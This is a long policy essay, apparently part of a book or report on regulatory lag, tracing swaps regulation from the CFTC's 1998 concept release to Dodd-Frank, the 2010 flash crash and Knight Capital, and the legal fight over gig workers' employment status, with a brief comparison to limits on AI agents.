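Brooksley Born became chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) in 1996. By mid-1997, dealers reported $28.7 trillion in outstanding swaps and related contracts, about two and a half times the total at the end of 1994. A government audit counted 360 substantial losses by customers, more than half of which involved complaints about dealers' sales practices. Merrill Lynch agreed to pay Orange County, California, $400 million over derivatives sales that the county blamed for its bankruptcy. In December 1994, the CFTC had used its remaining power over fraud to act against an affiliate of Bankers Trust that sold swaps.

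On 7 May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) issued *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, a concept release, which is a set of questions an agency publishes before deciding whether to propose rules. The CFTC asked whether it should let firms clear swaps, change who could trade them, or require dealers to register, hold capital, keep records and report their trades. It said it had "no preconceived result in mind" and invited evidence for looser rules as well as tighter ones. It also promised that any new restriction would apply only to future transactions.

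Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), objected the same day. They announced "grave concerns" through the Treasury's Office of Public Affairs (1998) and questioned the CFTC's jurisdiction. The dispute had been building since an April meeting, which POGO's *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* describes using released documents. On 5 June the three men sent Congress a proposal to bar the CFTC temporarily from issuing new rules on swaps.

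Their best argument was that the release threatened existing contracts. Lawrence Summers, in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*, explained that the release implied that many swaps might be futures. The CFTC could exempt most futures from the requirement to trade on an exchange, but not futures on most individual companies' shares or bonds, which Congress had banned in 1982. If swaps on such securities were futures, they were illegal, and a party that had lost money on one might refuse to pay.

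The danger that courts would void derivatives contracts was real. In 1990 an American court had treated contracts on Brent crude oil as futures. A year later Britain's highest court ruled that local councils had no power to enter into swaps, and the banks that had dealt with them lost heavily. The Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)* concludes that a plain reading of the old law suggested that it covered swaps, and warns that an adverse ruling could have voided contracts worth trillions of dollars.

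Summers's other arguments were weaker. He said that business was starting to move abroad, but his evidence was anecdotal, including an unnamed software company that had reportedly chosen Britain. He also argued that large institutions could protect themselves, that traders could hardly manipulate markets as large as those for currencies and interest rates, and that anyone who wanted more regulation had to prove the need for it. According to InvestmentNews, James Leach, chairman of the House banking committee, complained that the CFTC had less financial expertise than the regulators opposing it.

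Born replied that her staff had looked for signs of disruption in the market and found none. She warned that if a crisis came after Congress had acted, the CFTC could not respond and no other regulator would have authority over parts of the market. She also quoted Greenspan, who had said on the day of the release that nobody would know how vulnerable the structure was "until we have it really tested". Under pressure, she promised on 24 July not to propose new rules on swaps before Congress reconvened the following year.

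### Long-Term Capital Management

Two months later Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund in Connecticut with two Nobel laureates among its partners, nearly collapsed. The fund bet mainly that the prices of similar bonds would move closer together. At the start of 1998 it had less than $5 billion of its own capital and about $125 billion in assets, most of them bought with borrowed money. Its derivatives had a notional amount of more than $1 trillion. After Russia defaulted on part of its debt in August, investors rushed to the safest bonds and the price gaps widened. By late September the fund had lost most of its capital.

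Each of the fund's banks knew its own trades with the fund but not the fund's total position. If the fund had defaulted, they would all have had to replace their swaps and sell the securities they held as collateral, in markets that were already falling. On 23 September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the banks together but lent no money itself, and 14 firms paid about $3.6 billion for 90 per cent of the fund.

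The rescue weakened the claim that sophisticated firms could look after themselves, because the fund's creditors included most of Wall Street's largest banks. The industry's position did not change, and on 13 October the Securities Industry Association opposed the CFTC's initiative in a letter to the agency, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Concept Release* (1998). Eight days later, a law took effect barring the CFTC from making new rules on swaps until 30 March 1999.

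Born left office in June 1999. That November her successor, William Rainer, joined Greenspan, Levitt and Summers, who was by then Treasury secretary, in a unanimous report. It was the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999). They recommended that Congress exclude most financial swaps between large institutions from the law that the CFTC enforced, to remove "a cloud of legal uncertainty". They also recommended removing legal obstacles to clearing, provided that a regulator supervised the clearing houses. They said that regulation might still become necessary and promised to keep watching the market.

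### The 2000 Act

Members of the House introduced the final bill, the *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2000), on 14 December 2000. It built on a bill the House had passed in October. Congress attached it to a large spending bill, and it became law on 21 December.

The Act actively restricted the regulation of swaps. It excluded most financial swaps between large institutions from the CFTC's authority, and for swaps offered by banks it stated that the agency "shall not exercise regulatory authority". The SEC could still pursue fraud in swaps on securities, but it could not require firms to report or keep records as a precaution against fraud. States could no longer use their gambling laws against swaps covered by the Act. The Act also largely exempted energy and metals contracts, although the Working Group had wanted to keep commodities in limited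 supply under the CFTC.

A separate provision addressed the legal risk that Summers had described by preventing parties from escaping a swap merely because it failed to meet the terms of an exemption. Congress could have enacted only that protection and left regulators free to make rules for new contracts, which were all the CFTC had ever proposed to regulate. Instead, it used legal certainty for existing contracts to justify barring rules on new ones. The Act also left the original question unsettled, since one clause states that nothing in the Act implies that a swap is or is not a futures contract.

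The Act made clearing easier but left it voluntary. Large banks cleared many interest-rate swaps through a clearing house in London to reduce their own risk. No clearing house handled credit default swaps on a significant scale until 2009. In a credit default swap, one party collects regular fees and promises to pay the other if a borrower or a bond defaults.

Legislators therefore had a warning, a proposal and a recent example of the danger. This was more information than Collingridge's dilemma would suggest, although Born did not know how the danger would unfold. Three other authorities and a well-organised industry opposed her. The Treasury Department told Congress in July 1998 that it had negotiated the wording of its bill with market participants, who had wanted the bill to go further. Dealers could point to benefits that looked certain: a growing business, cheaper protection for companies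 and record trading revenues of $2.35 billion in the first quarter of 1998. The cost of a crisis was hypothetical and would fall mostly on people with no part in the debate.

Born's task was harder still because Summers asked for evidence of a need to regulate. The best evidence would have come from reports of who owed what to whom, the kind of reporting the CFTC was asking about. The Act kept much of that evidence unavailable by prohibiting the SEC from requiring routine reports.

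### Growth, and the collapse of AIG

The Bank for International Settlements estimated the notional amount of over-the-counter derivatives at $80 trillion at the end of 1998. The estimate rose to about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 and $142 trillion at the end of 2002. It exceeded $400 trillion by the end of 2006 and peaked at about $673 trillion in June 2008, before falling below $600 trillion at the end of that year.

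These totals measure the growth of the market better than the growth of its risks. The notional amount fell in the second half of 2008, but the market value of the contracts rose from about $20 trillion to more than $30 trillion, because large price moves had made many of them very valuable to one side and very costly to the other. Most contracts concerned interest rates, but credit default swaps, which grew from about $6 trillion at the end of 2004 to $58 trillion at the end of 2007, were the ones that ruined the insurer American International Group (AIG).

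AIG's financial products unit had sold credit default swaps with a notional amount of more than $500 billion. The dangerous part, nearly $80 billion, covered complex securities built largely from American mortgages. Buyers trusted AIG's high credit rating, so the unit did not have to set money aside when it sold them the swaps. But many contracts required it to hand over cash if the securities lost value or if AIG's rating fell. Both happened in 2008, and AIG could not raise the money. On 16 September, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG $85 billion.

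The credit default swaps on these and similar securities lost about $28 billion in 2008, and AIG as a whole lost $99 billion. The government eventually committed up to $182 billion to the rescue. It recovered all the money it paid out and made a profit of about $23 billion, but that outcome was uncertain in September 2008.

### What Dodd-Frank changed

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010. Its derivatives title repealed the main prohibitions of the 2000 Act and gave the CFTC authority over most swaps and the SEC authority over swaps on individual securities. It required dealers to register, hold capital and report their trades to data repositories. The CFTC could require firms to clear standardised swaps and trade many of them on regulated platforms. By then, exchanges and regulators were already struggling with trading algorithms in the stock market.

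When a swap goes to a clearing house, the original contract becomes two, each between one party and the clearing house, which takes on what the other party owed. Both parties hand over initial margin, a deposit against losses from a default, and settle gains and losses every day. If one fails, the clearing house uses its deposit, then a fund to which all members contribute. This protects firms from one another but concentrates risk in the clearing house, a drawback that the President's Working Group had mentioned in 1999.

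The first clearing requirement took effect on 11 March 2013 and covered common interest-rate swaps and credit default swaps on standard indices. Swaps that are too unusual to clear came under separate margin rules. The largest dealers began exchanging initial margin in September 2016, and smaller firms joined in stages. Regulators postponed the last stage from 2020 to 2021 to ease the burden on smaller firms, and then to September 2022 because of the pandemic. The SEC's rules for dealers in swaps on securities did not take effect until October 2021.

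Congress and the regulators left several gaps:

- Companies such as airlines and farm businesses need not clear swaps that they use to hedge their commercial risks. Imposing margin on them would tie up cash, and they are less likely than banks to spread losses through the financial system.
- Banks with assets of $10 billion or less can also use this exception.
- The Treasury exempted most foreign-exchange swaps and forwards in 2012, arguing that they were short-term and that their settlement system already worked well.
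- The clearing requirement and the margin rules generally apply only to new contracts, so old ones could run to their end, a concession to people who had relied on the earlier law.

Resistance to Dodd-Frank continued after it became law. In December 2014 Congress again used a spending bill to change derivatives law, this time narrowing a section of Dodd-Frank that would have pushed some swaps business out of insured banks. Even so, about three-quarters of outstanding interest-rate derivatives, measured by notional amount, now go through clearing houses.

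### Would earlier rules have prevented the crisis?

The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, concluded in 2011 that the 2000 Act's ban on regulating these derivatives was "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". Under a margin rule of 5 per cent of the notional amount, for example, AIG would have had to deposit almost $4 billion when it sold protection on nearly $80 billion of mortgage-related securities. That would have made the business far less attractive, and a reporting rule would have shown regulators its size before 2008.

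Clearing also worked when Lehman failed. The London clearing house closed out Lehman's interest-rate swaps, which had a notional amount of about $9 trillion, using only part of Lehman's deposit, and no other member lost money. However, people who argue that regulators should not have acted earlier can cite the same case, because the banks had cleared those swaps voluntarily.

There are good reasons to doubt that the 1998 initiative would have stopped the crisis. The CFTC had proposed no rules, and it would have had to write them before the market for credit default swaps took off. At the end of 1998, interest-rate and currency contracts made up 98 per cent of the over-the-counter market. The CFTC's authority over AIG's contracts would have been open to challenge. Those contracts were too customised for a clearing house to accept, so a rule that covered only standard products, like the 2013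 requirement, would have missed them. AIG ran much of the business from London and might have moved more of it outside the CFTC's jurisdiction.

The crisis also had causes that swap rules would not have addressed. Lenders made bad mortgages, and Lehman and others financed long-term assets with loans they had to renew every day. AIG lost more than $20 billion by lending out securities that belonged to its insurance companies and investing the cash in mortgage securities, although state regulators supervised those companies. The federal Office of Thrift Supervision had authority over AIG's parent company but did not use it to stop the swaps business.

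On this evidence, rules adopted in 1998 would probably not have prevented the fall in house prices or the bank failures that followed. But margin and reporting rules adopted before about 2005 could have greatly reduced AIG's exposure. The 2000 Act did its greatest harm by preventing regulators from responding as the market changed. In October 2008 Greenspan conceded to Congress that he had been partly wrong to resist regulating derivatives and that credit default swaps needed restraint.

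### The four dates

The lag starts on 22 January 1993, when the CFTC published its exemption for swaps in the Federal Register and the period of fastest growth began. Counting from the early 1980s, when dealers were already arranging swaps, would add about a decade.

| Stage | Date | Event | Time since previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 7 May 1998 | The CFTC issues its concept release | 5 years 3 months |
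| Enactment | 21 July 2010 | The Dodd-Frank Act becomes law | 12 years 2 months |
| Application | 11 March 2013 | The first clearing requirement takes effect | 2 years 8 months |
| First enforcement | 16 October 2013 | JPMorgan agrees to pay the CFTC $100 million over manipulative trading in credit default swaps | 7 months |

The legal lag is almost 21 years. The JPMorgan case used Dodd-Frank's new prohibition on manipulative trading, which had applied since 2011. A penalty under the reporting rules came only in September 2015, when Deutsche Bank agreed to pay $2.5 million. The CFTC had acted against fraud in swaps in 1994, but that power did not limit the exposures that firms built up honestly. For nine years and seven months of the 12 years between recognition and enactment, the 2000 Act kept the regulators from making the rules that Born had asked about.

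## High-frequency trading and the 2010 flash crash

Congress let the swaps market grow by forbidding regulation of it, but in the American stock market the SEC's own rules helped create high-frequency trading, which the agency later had to catch up with. High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell large numbers of securities, usually holding each one for seconds or less. They profit from being faster than other traders, and a series of rules between 1998 and 2007 made speed more valuable.

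### How the rules rewarded speed

In the mid-1990s, people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange still matched most orders for the shares listed there. A 1998 SEC rule gave venues that match orders by computer a clearer legal footing. By April 2001 the SEC had required exchanges to quote prices in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar, so the smallest usual gap between a share's buying and selling price fell from 6.25 cents to one cent. Investors paid less to trade, but dealers earned so little on each share that they had to trade in large volumes.

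In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS to join competing trading venues into one national market. Its Rule 611 requires venues to have policies that prevent trades at a worse price than another venue is displaying (Morrison Foerster, 2026). If one exchange offers a share at $20.01, a buyer's order should not go through at $20.02 somewhere else. The rule is known as the trade-through rule because it bans trading "through" the best price (Katten, *The SEC Is Through With the Trade-Through Rule*).

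The rule protected only quotations that computers could access immediately, which put floor trading at a disadvantage. It also let a new venue attract orders by displaying the best price. The New York Stock Exchange's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from about 79 per cent in January 2005 to about 25 per cent in October 2009. With trading spread over many venues, a firm with fast connections to all of them could see a price change on one and act on the others before anyone else.

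The SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins, voted against the Order Protection Rule in 2005. On 11 June 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal it, and Atkins blamed it for "unintended consequences" that had held the markets back (SEC, 2026). The proposal would be one of the largest changes to the American stock market in two decades, according to WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026). Comments were due by 17 August (Sidley, *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule*, 2026). Schmerken (2026), in *SEC's Bid to End Order Protection Rule Stirs Industry Debate*, reports that many commenters agree that the rule multiplied venues and scattered trading among them.

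High-frequency trading also spread in futures markets, where Regulation NMS never applied, so the rule was not the only cause. The E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, trades on a single exchange in Chicago. According to a CFTC speech published by A-Team Insight, high-frequency traders accounted for about a third of volume on American futures exchanges.

### How a high-frequency trader earns money

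Many of these firms are market makers, which offer to buy and to sell the same share at the same time. Suppose a firm offers to buy at $20.00 and sell at $20.01. If it buys 100 shares from one investor and sells them to another, it earns $1, and the exchange may add a small rebate for posting the offers. But if bad news cuts the share's value to $19.95 before the firm can cancel its offer to buy, a faster trader will sell it 100 shares at the old price. The firm then loses $5, as much as it earns from buying and selling 100 shares five times.

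Other firms profit by being that faster trader. When the E-mini falls in Chicago, they sell the matching shares in the New York area within milliseconds, before slower firms have changed their prices. Each side has to keep spending on speed because the other does.

The research firm TABB Group estimated that high-frequency trading peaked in 2009 at about 61 per cent of American share volume. Later estimates are closer to half, and the Congressional Research Service gave a figure of about 55 per cent in 2016. These figures are rough because the SEC has never legally defined the practice.

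### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

The staffs of the two regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of their report. The times below are New York time.

- *2:30 p.m.* Worry about Greek debt had already pushed the Dow Jones index down about 2.5 per cent. Outstanding orders to buy the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.
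- *2:32.* A mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. It used an algorithm that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. In an earlier sale, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts. This time it took 20 minutes.
- *2:41 to 2:44.* High-frequency traders had bought about 3,300 of the contracts and now began to sell them. The E-mini fell 3 per cent in four minutes. Their rapid trading raised the volume, so the mutual fund's algorithm sold faster.
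- *2:45:13 to 2:45:27.* High-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. They traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Orders to buy fell to $58 million, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent.
- *2:45:28.* The exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.
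- *2:45 to 3:00.* Individual stocks kept falling. Many firms' systems had stopped by themselves when prices moved too far, and a significant number of market makers withdrew. Some orders to sell found no buyer except at "stub quotes", absurd prices that market makers posted only to meet a duty to keep quoting. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40, some at a penny and some at $100,000.

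Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54 p.m. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some falling stocks, but CME Group, which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, found that orders moved to venues that had not slowed trading. By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal, and that evening the exchanges agreed to cancel the most extreme trades.

The crash took less than half an hour from the start of the large sale. The regulators published preliminary findings twelve days later, but CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the full findings to 30 September, almost five months after the crash. The regulators' staffs had to combine records from many markets that used different formats.

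Regulators blamed the large sale and the way other programs reacted to it. *The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed trading records for the E-mini, found that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash and had traded that day much as they did on the three days before. The two accounts are compatible, because the high-frequency firms' programs made the fall faster by behaving as usual in a thin market.

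In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, the Justice Department charged the trader Navinder Sarao with fraud and manipulation, according to Encyclopedia.pub. He had placed thousands of E-mini orders that he planned to cancel, a trick called spoofing that makes supply look larger than it is. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

### Knight Capital

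On 1 August 2012 a software error ruined Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, but did not crash the market. Knight had left an unused function in its order-routing program, and had broken that function in 2005 while moving some code. In July 2012 the firm installed new code incorrectly, and certain orders then set off the old function, which could not detect when it had filled an order and so kept sending more orders.

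In the first 45 minutes of trading, Knight's system sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. According to the SEC (2013), an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013).

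A halt triggered by the price of one stock offers little protection against such an error, because a firm can lose large sums on many stocks that each move only slightly. An automatic check inside the firm, such as one comparing the orders leaving the router with those coming in, would have worked better. Since 2011 the SEC's market access rule had required brokers to have controls that stop erroneous orders before they reach an exchange. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under that rule.

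### The fast responses

After the crash, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton called for "deep breath mechanisms" to give markets time to recover (*Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*). The SEC approved the first of these on 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash. If a stock in the S&P 500 moved 10 per cent within five minutes, every American venue had to stop trading it for five minutes. The SEC extended the scheme to more stocks and some funds in September.

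In April 2013 the exchanges began replacing these halts with price bands, which block trades too far from a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies the limit is usually 5 per cent. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses. Exchanges also lowered the threshold for stopping the whole market from a fall of 10 per cent to 7 per cent. The old threshold did not trigger a halt on 6 May 2010, while the new one stopped trading four times in March 2020.

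The halts have not always worked well. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300 halts, and the prices of many exchange-traded funds fell far below the value of the shares they held, partly because traders could not value a fund while some of the shares it held were not trading.

An alternative to halts is to require market makers to keep trading, but such a duty tends to fail when it is needed most. Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2025) found that firms that had signed agreements to act as market makers bought when a single stock plunged, but joined the selling when several stocks fell together.

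### The slow responses

A consolidated audit trail is a single record of every order in American stocks and options, from the first instruction to the trade or cancellation. Such a record would have saved investigators much of their work in 2010. The SEC proposed it on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash, and ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build it on 18 July 2012, according to the timeline in the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017). The exchanges and FINRA did not submit a plan until September 2014, replaced it five months later, and won approval in November 2016. The first contractor lost the job in 2019. Brokers started reporting in June 2020, according to SIFMA's *Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT)*, and the exchanges declared the system complete on 15 July 2024.

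The market kept growing in the meantime. The 2016 plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) reports that the 2025 budget exceeded $248 million, against an original estimate of $55.8 million. In January 2026, after complaints about privacy, the SEC dropped the requirement to store customers' names and other personal details, so investigators must again ask brokers who placed an order. The SEC is now reviewing the whole system, less than two years after it was completed.

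The CFTC's attempt to regulate automated trading firms failed. Regulation AT, which the agency proposed in December 2015 after a consultation in 2013, included controversial requirements that some trading firms that held no customers' money register and show the agency their source code without a subpoena. All 19 letters from a second round of comments expressed concern. The CFTC offered a softer version in November 2016 but voted three to two to drop the whole project in June 2020.

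Chairman Heath Tarbert argued in the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) that the proposed rule, Reg AT, would have "frozen in time" a list of controls from 2015, although futures volumes had since grown by more than half. The agency replaced Reg AT with three general principles for exchanges, which it had discussed at length with the industry, according to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020). Berkovitz replied in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on Proposed Rules for Electronic Trading* (2020) that the principles were likely to have "no practical effect", because exchanges already did most of what they required.

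Europe did require high-frequency traders to register. A German law that took effect in May 2013 made them obtain a licence and label the orders their algorithms generated. The EU adopted similar rules in 2014 as part of a wider law, MiFID II, which applied from 3 January 2018. Firms must test their algorithms, tell regulators they use them, and be able to cancel all their orders at once.

### Why the halts came first

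The SEC and the exchanges set a halt's trigger in advance, and a computer applies it. On 6 May the five-second pause took effect while people at many firms were still checking whether the prices on their screens were real. Nobody had to decide who was at fault first. The official report came almost five months after the crash, and the charges against Sarao came nearly five years after it.

Halts were also easier to agree on. They applied to everyone trading a stock, revealed no trade secrets and cost little when prices were calm. Exchanges already had the means to halt trading, and the SEC introduced the halts as a pilot that it could change or end. Regulation AT would have put its costs on particular firms, which had good reason to fight it, and required the CFTC to define which kinds of automated trading were risky. The German law shows that these obstacles can be overcome. But the American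 proposal was also still pending when the administration changed, and the new commissioners disliked its approach.

### The comparison with AI

Automatic halts suit AI systems that act faster than people can supervise them. If a company lets an AI agent move money, a limit set in advance can stop the agent after a few strange payments, whereas a warning email may go unread, as happened at Knight. The flash crash also resembles gradual disempowerment in that serious harm came from many programs that each did roughly what their owners intended.

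The analogy fails for slow changes. A trading halt depends on a price, which markets publish continuously and traders can compare with the price five minutes earlier. There is no such figure for the share of hiring or lending decisions that people still make. A fall from 60 to 55 per cent in a year would not look like an emergency. A legislature could write triggers into AI law, as Liu proposes for warehouses, but officials would first have to collect the figures and decide what level was too low.

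A pause also works only if people can step back in when it ends. Buyers returned to the E-mini after the five-second pause, and the exchanges could cancel the worst trades the same evening. A bank that has dismissed its loan officers cannot restore their judgement by switching off its software for a day. The halts did not change the delegation of trading to computers, which resumed trading as soon as each pause ended. They made it safer to rely on machines, and may have made that reliance easier to accept.

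### The four dates

The lag starts on 6 April 2005, when the SEC adopted Regulation NMS. The table traces the market access rule, the main American rule that controls automated orders before they reach an exchange.

| Stage | Date | Event | Time since previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 13 January 2010 | The SEC asks for comments on high-frequency trading and proposes the market access rule | 4 years 9 months |
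| Enactment | 3 November 2010 | The SEC adopts the rule | 10 months |
| Application | 14 July 2011 | Brokers have to comply with most of it | 8 months |
| First enforcement | 16 October 2013 | Knight Capital agrees to pay $12 million | 2 years 3 months |

The legal lag is eight and a half years. It falls to a little over six if the count starts in July 2007, when Rule 611 began to apply. The first trading halt came only 41 days after the crash, on 16 June 2010, and paused trading in shares of the Washington Post Company. The audit trail took more than 14 years from proposal to completion.

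## Gig work and management by algorithm

Ride-hailing and delivery companies used software to make many of a manager's decisions about staff, while treating most of the people it managed as self-employed. Britain, California and the European Union have all tried to bring this work under labour law. British courts did so by applying a statute from 1996. California's legislature passed a new law, but voters largely exempted the app companies from it a year later. The EU gave its member states until 2 December 2026 to write a new directive into national law, and most missed the deadline.

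### What the software decides

Gig workers find work through an app, one job at a time. A ride-hailing app picks a driver for each passenger, calculates the pay and gives the driver a few seconds to accept. After the trip, the passenger rates the driver from one to five stars. In London in 2016, Uber expected drivers to keep an average rating of at least 4.4. It warned those who fell below that and removed those who did not improve. The app also logged drivers out for ten minutes if they kept declining trips.

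Platforms call suspending or closing a gig worker's account "deactivation", and it amounts to suspension or dismissal. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for stricter rules, conducted the survey, and the results are self-reported.

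Some penalties are harder to see than dismissal. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against a Deliveroo system that gave riders worse access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. Riders who lost access to the busiest shifts lost income.

Ordinary employers now use similar tools. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) describes an OECD survey in which 90 per cent of American managers said their firm had at least one tool for algorithmic management, compared with 79 per cent in Europe and 40 per cent in Japan.

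### Why the old tests fit badly

Minimum wages, sick pay and protection against dismissal are mostly limited to employees. Courts have traditionally decided who is an employee by asking who controls the work, who supplies the tools, and whether the worker can refuse jobs, send a substitute or make a profit. California's courts relied on a long list of such factors from a 1989 case about cucumber pickers.

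An Uber driver looks self-employed by some of these measures and employed by others. Drivers own their cars, choose their hours and may work for a competitor the same evening. But they cannot set the fare, build up their own customer base or negotiate the contract. The tests were written for workplaces where an employer who controlled the work usually controlled the hours too. An app can let workers choose their hours while controlling almost everything else, so in Bennett Moses's terms, the premise of the old rule no longer holds.

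### Uber v Aslam in Britain

Uber began operating in London in 2012. Two of its drivers, Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, took it to an employment tribunal to claim the minimum wage and paid holiday. British law gives these rights to employees and also to "workers", a category between employees and the self-employed that generally has no protection against unfair dismissal. Uber argued that it was only a booking agent and that each driver ran a small business with passengers as its customers. On 28 October 2016 the tribunal ruled for the drivers and called the idea that Uber in London was 30,000 small businesses "faintly ridiculous". Uber lost two appeals, and the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed a third on 19 February 2021.

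The Supreme Court looked at how the work was done rather than starting from Uber's written contracts, because Parliament had passed the statute to protect people with too little bargaining power to refuse such terms. Uber set the fares and the contract terms, penalised drivers who declined trips, managed them through ratings and kept them from dealing directly with passengers. On this reasoning, management by software is evidence of control, as a foreman's orders would be.

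On 17 March 2021 Uber began giving its British drivers, who numbered more than 70,000, holiday pay, a pension and a guaranteed minimum wage. However, the wage guarantee covered only the time from accepting a trip to completing it, whereas the court had counted as working time all the time drivers were logged in, in their area and willing to accept trips.

The judgment does not cover every platform. In November 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that Deliveroo riders had no employment relationship that would entitle their union to compulsory bargaining, mainly because they could send someone else to make a delivery. Deliveroo had added a broad right to use substitutes to a new contract in 2017, while the union's application was pending. A company can therefore adjust its contracts and app to fit the latest ruling, although the change has to be genuine.

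### From Dynamex to Proposition 22

The delivery company Dynamex had turned its employed drivers into contractors in 2004. When they sued, the California Supreme Court replaced the long list of factors with a short test on 30 April 2018. Under this "ABC test", a person is an employee unless the company proves all of the following:

- A. The company does not control how the person does the work.
- B. The work falls outside the company's usual business.
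- C. The person has an independent trade or business of the same kind.

A plumber who repairs a shop's pipes passes Part B easily. This part is very hard for a ride-hailing company to meet, because the company has to show that driving passengers is not its usual business. Uber argued this, describing itself as a technology platform.

Assembly Bill 5 (AB5), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September 2019, extended the test to more areas of labour law from 1 January 2020. Uber and Lyft did not reclassify their drivers. The state sued, and on 10 August 2020 a judge ordered them to comply. The companies said they would suspend service in California, but an appeals court put the order on hold hours before the suspension was due to begin.

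Meanwhile, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other app companies had put their own law, Proposition 22, on the November ballot. They spent about $200 million on the campaign, roughly ten times as much as its opponents, and won with almost 59 per cent of the vote. The measure makes app-based drivers contractors but gives them some benefits, including a contribution to health insurance for those who work enough hours. It also guarantees 120 per cent of the minimum wage, but only for time between accepting a job and finishing it. The legislature can amend it only with a seven-eighths majority in each house.

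A union and several drivers challenged Proposition 22, arguing that the state constitution left power over compensation for workplace injuries to the legislature. The California Supreme Court rejected the argument on 25 July 2024. The legislature has since passed a law, signed by Governor Newsom in October 2025, that allows ride-hailing drivers to unionise while remaining contractors.

### Regulatory entrepreneurship

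Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry, two American law professors, had described this kind of strategy three years earlier in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017). They define it as pursuing a line of business in which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. Such a company starts in a legal grey area or breaks a rule, and grows quickly before officials respond. By the time they do, many people rely on the service, and the company can ask them to demand a change in the law.

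New York was an early example. In July 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting the growth of ride-hailing fleets. Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app, showing the long waits it said the limit would cause, and asked customers to contact the city. The city dropped the plan and did not impose a cap until 2018.

Swap dealers also won a favourable law before regulators could act, but they did it by lobbying Congress and agencies over a product few voters had heard of. Regulatory entrepreneurs need a popular product and a direct way to reach its users, which an app provides. AI assistants have both, so their makers could use the same strategy against a law limiting what people may delegate to an assistant.

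There is a case for the strategy. Old rules may protect established firms, as taxi licensing did, and a working service shows voters what they would lose. Proposition 22 also had a democratic mandate that few labour laws have. But the companies' growth had changed the choice voters faced. In 2012 California could have applied its labour law to a handful of start-ups. By 2020 enforcing it threatened the transport of millions of passengers and the income of hundreds of thousands of drivers. This is the entrenchment Collingridge described, except that the companies worked to bring it about.

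### What happened to pay, hours and jobs

There is little clean evidence on the effects of reclassifying gig workers as employees, because companies have often litigated, left the market or subcontracted instead of hiring them. After a 2020 ruling in Geneva made Uber Eats couriers employees, about 77 per cent of them lost their work, according to an Uber paper arguing against reclassification. A 2021 Spanish law presumed that delivery riders were employees, and Deliveroo left the country that year. Glovo kept using self-employed riders until it announced in December 2024 that it would hire them, which its parent company expected to cost about €100 million in 2025.

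A 2024 study from the Mercatus Center, a research group that favours free markets, found that self-employment in the affected occupations fell by about 10 per cent after California's AB5, and total employment by about 4 per cent, with no matching rise in ordinary jobs. The pandemic began ten weeks after the law took effect, which makes the comparison difficult. The study also cannot show what would have happened to Uber's drivers, since the company never reclassified them as employees.

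Pay floors for contractors show more clearly how regulation affects earnings. After New York City set a minimum hourly rate for app couriers in December 2023, the city reported that earnings rose from $11.72 an hour in early 2023 to $19.26 a year later. The apps responded by restricting when couriers could log in. In Seattle, which set a minimum for each delivery in 2024, the economists Yuan An, Andrew Garin and Brian Kovak found that pay per job rose but tips and the number of jobs fell, leaving the monthly earnings of the most active couriers unchanged.

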